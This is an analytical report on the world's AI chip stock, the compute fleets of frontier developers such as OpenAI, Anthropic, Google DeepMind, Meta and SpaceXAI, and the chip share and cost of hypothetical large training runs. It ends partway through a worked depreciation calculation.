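Chinese companies owned 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024. Nvidia has sold them roughly 400,000 H100e through official channels since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest are probably Huawei chips, since AMD sold only $390 million of its China model in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* originally left smuggled chips out of China's total, and Epoch AI now shows them as a separate category of owner. They do not add to the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded their sale to someone else. Most seem to have passed through server makers or small cloud companies in Asia, so the table above counts them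 under "everyone else", where they could make up between a tenth and half of the 3.2 million.

The evidence for smuggling is indirect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. US prosecutors indicted several Supermicro employees in 2026, accusing them of sending at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion.

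Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share from 6% to between 7% and 14%. Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. This estimate is only roughly comparable with the first, because customs records show where chips are rather than who owns them. Neither estimate counts the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries toward China's share, a practice US rules still allowed in early 2026.

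Even at the highest estimate of smuggling, all Chinese companies together would have about 2.8 million H100e, not much more than Meta alone. Individual Chinese sites are small too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Who uses the chips

Ownership doesn't reliably show how much computing power AI developers can use, so Epoch AI separately estimates how much five of them have available for research, training and inference. The five include Meta Superintelligence Labs, which is Meta's division for frontier models and basic AI research, and SpaceXAI, the new name of xAI. The ranges are 90% intervals.

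| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier and 38% of an operational stock of 16 million. If chips took two quarters to install, the operational stock would be only 12 million. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also fall, because they depend on installation time too. The five would then have about 5.7 million H100e, or 47% of the operational stock.

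So more than half of the world's running AI chips were probably being used for something else. Epoch AI suggests they were used by smaller language-model developers and companies that run freely available models, and for AI in images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Many of these chips are used for profitable work, so a frontier developer would have to outbid their current users to get them.

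### OpenAI's fleet, from its electricity

OpenAI reports that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into computing power in four steps.

1. It decides what the gigawatts measure. They could be IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, or they could include cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI gives IT power a probability of 90%, partly because the other reading leaves OpenAI with surprisingly few chips, just over 1 million H100e. It also allows for rounding and for mistakes in the published figure. The median is 1,950 megawatts, with a range from 1,441 to 2,291.
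2. It works out which chips use that power. OpenAI rented almost only Nvidia hardware up to 2025, mostly on contracts of several years, so old chips stay while new ones arrive. Each year's additions should therefore resemble what Nvidia had recently sold outside China.
3. It divides the power by what each chip needs. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts once its share of the server, the network and other equipment is included. A GB200 takes about 2,090 watts.
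4. It converts the chips into H100e. A GB200 counts as 2.53.

A simplified version of the calculation gives nearly the same result. Epoch AI's chip mix for the end of 2025 contains about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. At that ratio, 1,900 megawatts can power about 663,000 Hoppers and 448,000 Blackwells, or 1.80 million H100e. The full model, which also includes older A100s and all the uncertainties, has a median of 1.74 million.

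The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. The same 1.9 gigawatts would amount to 1.3 million H100e if OpenAI had used only Hoppers, and 2.3 million if it had used only Blackwell GB200s. A longer deployment lag therefore lowers the estimate, because it means OpenAI had fewer Blackwells running by December 2025.

### The same fleet, from its bills

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these sums to make a second estimate that does not rely on the electricity figures. A year's bill reflects the average size of the fleet during that year, but OpenAI's fleet was much larger in December than in January. Epoch AI therefore estimates the rate of spending at the end of the year, then divides it by the price of renting one H100e.

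If spending grew smoothly, OpenAI was paying at a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Divided by Epoch AI's figure of 1.64 million H100e, that is roughly $1.70 per H100e per hour, slightly more than the $1.30 to $1.60 implied by a SemiAnalysis survey of rental prices in August 2025.

| Method | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 (1.24–2.17) |
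| Cloud spending | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 1.64 (1.14–2.41) |

For the end of 2025, the two methods differ by only 6%. This is good evidence that the estimate is about right, because the electricity figures come from OpenAI and the spending figures come from press reports. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives a figure 32% higher. Rounding explains little of that gap, because 0.6 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.55 to 0.65, an error of 8% in either direction. The two methods' ranges still overlap widely. Epoch AI prefers the electricity method because it needs fewer assumptions to estimate the fleet on a particular date.

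Nvidia's annual report mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. The company may be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

### Anthropic's fleet

The best figure for Anthropic's electricity capacity comes from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

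The conversion into H100e also differs, because about half of Anthropic's capacity comes from Amazon's Trainium2 chips. These deliver about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that make up the rest. Raising the assumed share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, only 42% of OpenAI's bill. The annual bill would understate the size of its fleet if most of the growth came late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips. The memo may also be wrong. But Anthropic cannot have had a small fleet, because Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, alone held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e.

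### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google owns almost three times as much computing power as OpenAI rents, but it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5.0 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its AI computing goes to Google Cloud. That half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic, and chips running the Gemini models that Google sells to businesses, which count as DeepMind's use. The other half supports DeepMind's research and Gemini in consumer products, along with advertising, search, maps and much else.

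Epoch AI has to guess DeepMind's share of each half. It assumes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. The cloud figure rests on the reasoning that Gemini for businesses needs less than 1 million H100e because Google sells less to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does. The average is 46%, or 1.58 million H100e, but a share anywhere from a third to two thirds would be plausible.

Other evidence suggests a large share but isn't conclusive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on central activities that are mostly AI research, not far below OpenAI's research budget of $19 billion. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training uses 40% of all Google's computing power. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If half goes to the cloud business and 40% to DeepMind's training, only 10% is left for Gemini in consumer products,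 advertising and everything else.

Meta has the same problem in a simpler form, since it has no cloud business of comparable size. Its main competing use is the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users, which are also large AI models and support advertising sales of more than $200 billion a year. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, but core business spending includes some that is unrelated to AI. If 70% of capex was for AI and 51% was for the core business, recommender systems might have received as little as 30% of the AI money, or far more.

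Analysts on a podcast estimated that recommendation systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the capacity Meta added that year to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI assumes the lab had between 33% and 80% of Meta's running capacity, and acknowledges that this range is rough. It then adds about 90,000 H100 equivalents for chips Meta may have been renting by December.

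SpaceXAI has by far the narrowest range because nearly all its chips are in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX has described the contents of both in some detail. Colossus 1 held about 276,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the first part of Colossus 2 held another 278,000. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much computing power the company rented elsewhere and whether any of the next 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were already running.

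### Chips that cloud companies run for others

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. The models then run on the cloud company's chips for its own customers, so it is debatable whether these chips should count as part of the developer's fleet.

Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for the chips that cloud companies use to run their models. Anthropic pays for this computing power, records all the revenue and passes part of it to the cloud company. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, and until 2026 it recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. Since a new agreement in April 2026, it has received no share. Epoch AI's estimates follow each company's accounts, so they include these chips for Anthropic but probably not for OpenAI.

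This makes the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic look smaller than it is. By the published figures, OpenAI had 46% more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. These chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, and Microsoft's could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's. Excluding them for both raises the difference to about 63%, and including them for both, using the upper estimate for Microsoft, raises it to about 83%.

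The 10% figure for Anthropic is a rough estimate. Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in revenue shares in 2025, probably 20 to 40% of the sales made through them. That implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion, near the bottom of that range, so the true percentage could well be higher.

It makes more sense to leave these chips out when judging who can train a large model. Even if a developer earns money from them, it may not be able to take them from the cloud company's customers and use them for training.

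### The fleets in 2026

All five fleets have changed since these estimates, and Anthropic's has grown especially fast. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The Project Rainier campus in Indiana also grew by around 200,000 H100e over the first half of the year. Colossus 1 and the growth in Indiana would have brought Anthropic's total to about 1.7 million H100e by the middle of the year, as many as OpenAI had six months earlier. This total doesn't include Anthropic's part of Colossus 2.

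Anthropic is also buying its own chips. It ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s from Broadcom, which plans to deliver one gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 600,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 million H100e. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes the deployment as already under way.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. How many chips that pays for is uncertain because rental prices vary widely. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. These are probably Blackwells, in which case the price is about $4.50 an hour per H100e, compared with at most $1.60 in the August 2025 survey. For $40 billion a year, Anthropic could rent almost 2.9 million H100e at $1.60, but only about 1 million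 at $4.50. It probably had more than 1 million by the summer, which would mean it pays less than $4.50 on average.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Outside forecasts put both OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The electricity method will need changes by then, because Nvidia's sales will no longer show which chips use OpenAI's gigawatts. OpenAI has also agreed to use AMD's chips, Trainium and a custom chip from Broadcom.

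SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus sites by mid-2026. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, so Epoch AI estimates that around 1.1 million were available to SpaceXAI, or fewer if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is large. Google's contract reduces that by another 280,000 from October, but Colossus 2 is still growing and may reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

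## What share of the world's chips does the largest training run occupy?

Run A would occupy about 162,500 H100s for 90 days. That is 1% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Run B would have needed 10% of that total, and more than 90% of the chips OpenAI was using at the time.

### Working out the number of chips

These figures come from the formula given earlier, which divides a run's training compute by the compute one chip performs during the run. For Run A, suppose the developer trains at 16 bits on H100s and reaches 40% of their peak speed.

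1. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion (9.89e14) operations a second, and 40% of that is about 396 trillion.
2. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so each chip performs about 3.08e21 FLOP during the run.
3. Dividing Run A's 5e26 FLOP by 3.08e21 gives about 162,500 chips.

Run B needs ten times as many, or about 1.6 million.

The same numbers apply to most other chips if they are counted in H100e. H100e compares chips by their 8-bit speed, but Epoch AI notes that halving the number of bits usually doubles peak speed, so most chips have the same speed relative to the H100 at 16 bits as at 8. A developer with Nvidia's GB200s, which count as 2.53 H100e each, would need about 64,000 of them for Run A.

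A run's share of the world's chips also depends on the date, because the stock grows quickly. The table assumes that chips start running one quarter after delivery.

| End of | Running stock (million H100e) | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6.7 | 2.4% | 24% |
| December 2025 | 16 | 1.0% | 10% |
| September 2026 | about 32 | 0.5% | 5% |

The September 2026 figure is the earlier extrapolation of 40 million H100e delivered, minus the about 8 million delivered in the last three months. A longer installation lag would raise all the shares. If it were two quarters, Run B would have needed 14% of the chips running at the end of 2025.

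xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the first row is probably closest to the time when it trained the model. Even then, a run of that size needed less than 3% of the world's running chips.

### Utilisation, precision and length

The 40% utilisation figure is close to the 38 to 43% that Meta achieved with Llama 3. Utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow, and Run A needs ten times as many chips as Meta used, so 40% may be a little high.

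*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a much lower range, 15 to 35%, for the main stage of training at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu assume these companies train on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so their range is probably too low for developers with unrestricted hardware. At 25%, the middle of the range, Run A would need 260,000 chips.

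Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 suggest a higher utilisation than Meta's. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one chip running for an hour. Over 90 days, that is about 114,000 chips, 30% fewer than Run A's 162,500. To perform 5e26 FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to sustain about 565 trillion operations a second, or 57% of the 16-bit peak. Meta got 43% with far fewer chips. Perhaps xAI did some of the training at 8 bits, where 565 trillion is only 29% of the peak. Epoch AI's estimate of either the H100-hours or the FLOP may also well be wrong, because it had to base both on xAI's vague public statements.

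Training at 8 bits would halve the number of chips needed if the developer did all the arithmetic at 8 bits and kept the same utilisation. Developers tend to keep some sensitive steps at higher precision, so they save less than half. It is also unclear how many developers train at 8 bits. Epoch AI believes the major ones do, but Denain and Wu count only one 8-bit model, MiniMax-M2, among those they examined from the two Chinese companies.

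A run that lasts twice as long also needs only half as many chips. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in February 2025, could have taken up to 165 days.

| Assumptions | Run A (H100s) | Run B (H100s) | Run B's share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, 25% utilisation, 90 days | 260,000 | 2.6 million | 16% |
| 16 bits, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 162,500 | 1.6 million | 10% |
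| 8 bits, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 81,000 | 810,000 | 5% |
| 16 bits, 40% utilisation, 180 days | 81,000 | 810,000 | 5% |
| 8 bits, 40% utilisation, 180 days | 41,000 | 410,000 | 2.5% |

Run A occupies less than 2% of the stock in every row, so the world almost certainly had enough chips for many runs of its size. The result for Run B depends more on the assumptions. In the first row it needs more chips than any of the five frontier developers had at the end of 2025, and in the last row each of them had enough.

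### The largest known runs

In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. It labels each estimate by how much evidence supports it. The table shows four of these models and Grok 4, with the number of H100s needed to train each in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Epoch AI's label | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
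| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1e25 | low precision | 6,800 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4e25 | low precision | 21,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5e26 | speculative | 49,000 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6e26 | high precision | 150,000 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5e26 | not in the list | 162,500 |

The Grok 3 estimate is based on the hardware xAI had available, the training time and the company's statements. We can check it roughly against the size of xAI's data centre. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 135 days to perform the estimated 4.6e26 FLOP. That just fits between the two dates, although it leaves little time for anything else.

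Epoch AI's training compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably much too low. It appears to be based on test scores, which Epoch AI uses when a developer gives too few details for a direct estimate. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to training compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. The estimate is the median across all the tests. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, for example, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24.

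In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used more direct evidence, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the middle of these ranges gives about 2.6e26 FLOP, four times the figure in the list. Even the low end of both ranges gives 1.2e26. The larger figure is more convincing because many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, as Transformer reports, and an estimate based on a model's scores will be too low if the model does worse than its size would suggest.

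Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP, twice as much as Run A, to follow the trend of OpenAI's earlier models.

Developers divide a training run into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, the developer improves the model with selected examples and tasks. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, then let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though that figure is a rough estimate from limited data.

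OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time than the company had while Anthropic's models were outperforming its own at coding. OpenAI therefore focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

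The largest training run of a period doesn't necessarily produce the best model. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so a developer without enough chips for the largest run could still compete.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in September 2026, but Grok 4, more than a year old, was still the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate. Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it had limited data from early 2025 onwards on closed frontier models, whose developers keep the details private. It can't estimate their compute from test scores either, because it does not trust the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computing they do for each answer. The largest real run of 2026 could easily have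 been several times the size of Run A without outsiders being able to tell.

### Can one data centre hold the run?

A single site has had enough chips for Run A since early 2025. Epoch AI's record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 set the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e, too few to finish Run A in 90 days at 16 bits, and again in February 2025 with 200,000, which was enough. By June 2025 the largest site had 300,000.

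Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports that by December 2025 the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 each month, at 16 bits. At 2.1e25 FLOP per run, that is about 4.2e26 FLOP a month, so the site could have done the arithmetic for Run A in about five weeks. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would be enough for Run B in about a month. One very large run would probably take somewhat longer than these estimates, because Lee counts many separate runs side by side, which need less coordination than a single run across the whole building.

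Under the standard assumptions, Run B did not yet fit into a single site in mid-2026. The largest site, Colossus 2, had about 1.1 million H100e, so Run B would have taken 133 days there at 16 bits or 67 days at 8 bits. If Colossus 2 grows to 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, as expected, Run B would fit within 90 days at 16 bits but would occupy 90% of the site. SpaceX's own laboratory could not use the whole site without breaking the company's contracts with Anthropic and Google or waiting for them to end.

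Electricity is the main obstacle to larger sites. Run B would need about 2.4 gigawatts of IT power with H100s, or 1.3 with GB200s. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, the Project Rainier campus that serves Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that companies may increasingly spread runs over several locations, because it is easier to find a few gigawatts in several places than in one.

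A developer could split a run like Meta's between cities, because each group of 128 chips held a complete copy of the model and the groups only had to combine their corrections at the end of each step. For a model the size of Meta's, the corrections come to about 810 gigabytes, which takes about six and a half seconds to send over a connection of one terabit a second. Utilisation falls if the chips wait for this transfer after every step, but if the sites exchange corrections less often, the copies of the model drift apart and the result may be worse.

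A run too large for one building is therefore possible but less efficient. The number of chips in the formula rises as utilisation falls, so a developer that spreads Run B over three sites may need more than 1.6 million H100e in total.

### The rest of the fleet

A developer needs most of its chips for other work, even while a large run is under way. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $500 million, which is about 10% of R&D compute spending and 7% of the combined total.

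The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, synthetic data (training data that a model generates), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Developers run many small experiments before a large run because a mistake in choosing data or designing the model is much cheaper to find on a few hundred chips than on 100,000.

These figures are fairly rough. Epoch AI took the spending totals from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports also said that OpenAI was spreading the cost of its research compute over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. If the period was four years, R&D compute cost about $7 billion, and the final runs were 7% of that.

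Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D spending before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share depends mostly on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. A company that copies what others have tried should need fewer experiments, so we might expect followers to spend a larger share on final runs. Three companies are too few to test this, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

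A final run can still occupy a large part of a developer's fleet while it lasts. If a developer uses 7% of a year's computing for one 90-day run, the run takes up nearly 30% of the developer's average fleet for the year during those 90 days. Epoch AI thinks that the GPT-4.5 run lasted from about May to September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 385,000 at the end of 2024, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of the year. With 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the run would have used 20% to 50% of the fleet. Josh You considered 50% an irresponsible share for OpenAI to commit a year later.

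The same range of 20% to 50% gives a rough idea of what OpenAI could have trained with its fleet of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. That share is 350,000 to 870,000 H100e, which would perform 1.1e27 to 2.7e27 FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, or two to five times Run A. Training entirely at 8 bits could double this, putting Run B just within reach at the upper end. That would have left half of OpenAI's chips for experiments and for serving about a billion users.

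Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show a similar preference for R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes these accounts, which the company filed before selling shares to the public. The last two rows below are the outlet's own estimates.

| Anthropic's compute spending ($ billion) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
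| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

At least 66% of the compute spending in the first half of 2026 therefore went to training, research and internal use, up from about 51% a year earlier. We can't tell how much of this paid for final training runs. The category also includes the computing Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its chips between training, research and serving customers.

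Anthropic describes its computing power as a single resource that all its workloads share, so it can presumably move at least some chips from one use to another. But if it had taken chips from customers to enlarge a training run in the first half of 2026, it would probably have lost several times the cost of those chips in sales. Its revenue in that period was $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for each dollar of the $2.38 billion it spent on computing to serve customers. The company also reports that customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

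### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, makes it harder to say which chips are training a model. In pre-training, the software compares the model's predictions with existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first generate the material it learns from. It makes many attempts at a problem, such as a math or programming task, and a program or another model scores them. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats.

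Most of the computing in this cycle goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work as answering a customer. The model writes one fragment of text at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each fragment, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. Denain and Wu therefore assume a utilisation of only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, and their appendix gives a range of 1 to 10%.

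This greatly affects how many chips a run needs. Suppose a developer spends 4e26 of Run A's 5e26 FLOP on pre-training at 40% utilisation and the remaining 1e26 on reinforcement learning at 10%. If both parts run at the same time for 90 days, each needs about 130,000 H100s. Reinforcement learning would take up half the chips while performing a fifth of the operations, and the run would need 60% more chips than the standard calculation gives. An analyst who knows only the total FLOP of a reasoning model may therefore underestimate the hardware used to train it.

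Reinforcement learning's share of a run's compute can also change quickly. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cited in September 2025, developers were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts with 1% as much compute as pre-training would match it in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year, because by then post-training would make up so much of a run that further growth would require much more total compute.

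Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training. The chips that produce the attempts do not have to exchange corrections at every step. They receive the latest version of the model and send back the attempts and their scores, so they can be in another building and may even be of another type. A developer could in principle use its inference chips for this work when few customers are online. The size of the whole fleet therefore matters more for this part of a run than it does for pre-training, and the size of the largest site matters less.

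Synthetic data raises a similar problem. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the chips are doing inference, but the purpose is training. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Two analysts with the same information could answer differently and give very different sizes for the same run.

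## What does the largest training run cost?

Run A costs between $0.6 billion and $7 billion, depending on what we count. The lowest figure covers electricity and the value the chips lose during training. The highest is the price of all the hardware.

| What the price covers | Run A ($ billion) | Run B ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost value of the hardware, plus electricity | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| Rent for the chip-hours, at $2.74 each | 0.96 | 9.6 |
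| The whole development programme, with experiments and staff | 1.8–2.5 | 13–25 |
| Buying the chips, servers and network | 6.8 | 68 |

All these figures assume that the developer trains on H100s for 90 days, with 162,500 chips for Run A and ten times as many for Run B. Run A then takes 351 million chip-hours and Run B about 3.5 billion.

### Renting the chips

At $2 an hour, Run A's chip-hours cost $0.7 billion and Run B's $7 billion, but by late 2026 most H100s cost more than that to rent. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users Documentation puts the price of a one-year rental at around $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s in 2024. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), it fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and was back up to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of transaction prices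 at neoclouds stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026.

The last two prices come from different indexes, so the gap may not exactly measure the rise since March. But the venture capital firm a16z also found large increases since January 2026, of 35% for H100 rents, 120% for B200 rents and 160% for H200 rents, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise up to March to growing demand, especially for AI agents and for image and video generation, and to a memory shortage. Some memory prices were on course to reach four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the increase in their memory costs, so some cloud companies postponed new clusters. AI developers also renewed their leases on older chips, which left few for anyone else. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it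 asked had none left.

Prices also vary a lot between sellers. The median advertised price across 36 listings in mid-October was $3.53, and Amazon charged $5.97 for H100s reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page updated that month. Run A would cost $1.2 billion at the median price and $2.1 billion at Amazon's. S&P Global Energy has started to publish daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips because buyers find it so hard to compare offers.

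A large developer would probably pay less per hour than these prices, because it signs longer contracts. SemiAnalysis reports that AI laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts. Longer contracts are cheaper per hour in China too. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* gives a five-year quote of 14.58 yuan per chip-hour, or about $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. A one-year quote from the same month comes to about 15.10 yuan.

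A developer with a long lease has to keep paying after the run ends. If it can only get 162,500 H100s by renting them for a year, it commits to $3.9 billion at $2.74 an hour per chip, four times the rent for the run itself. A five-year lease at $2 an hour per chip comes to $14 billion. A developer that needs the chips for experiments and customers anyway can reasonably count only 90 days of the rent as a cost of the run. An organisation that wants to train one model and stop would have to find someone to take over the lease.

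### The value that a run uses up

A company that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value during training. Cottier and colleagues calculated this loss for 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. They also priced models at cloud rental rates and estimated the full cost of developing four of them.

They start with the price of a chip, including its share of the server and the network. For Nvidia chips, they usually divide the price of a server by the number of chips inside and add 23% for the network that connects the servers. Google had never sold its TPUs, so they estimated a price by taking an average of what a TPU probably cost to make, around $2,200 to $2,700, and what a GPU of the same speed would have sold for, around $10,000 to $12,000. This gave roughly $5,000 for every TPU version.

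Two formulas then give the hardware cost of a run:

value at the start = purchase price ÷ e^(0.322 × age in years)

hardware cost = value at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.322 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value. That rate comes from earlier research, which found that GPUs' computation per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. When new chips offer 38% more computation per dollar, a year-old chip is worth 28% less, so the same run costs 28% less on it than on a new one.

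The second formula is an approximation because it assumes the chip loses value at a steady rate during the run, when the loss actually gets a little smaller each month. Over a full year, it would put the cost to the run at 32% of the chip's value instead of 28%, but over 90 days the difference hardly matters.

We can apply the method to Run A.

1. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that a complete H100 server cost about $34,000 per chip. With 23% added for the network, that is about $42,000.
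2. The run's 351 million chip-hours, divided by 8,760, are about 40,000 chip-years.
3. At $42,000 per chip and a yearly loss of 0.322, new hardware loses about $540 million in value.

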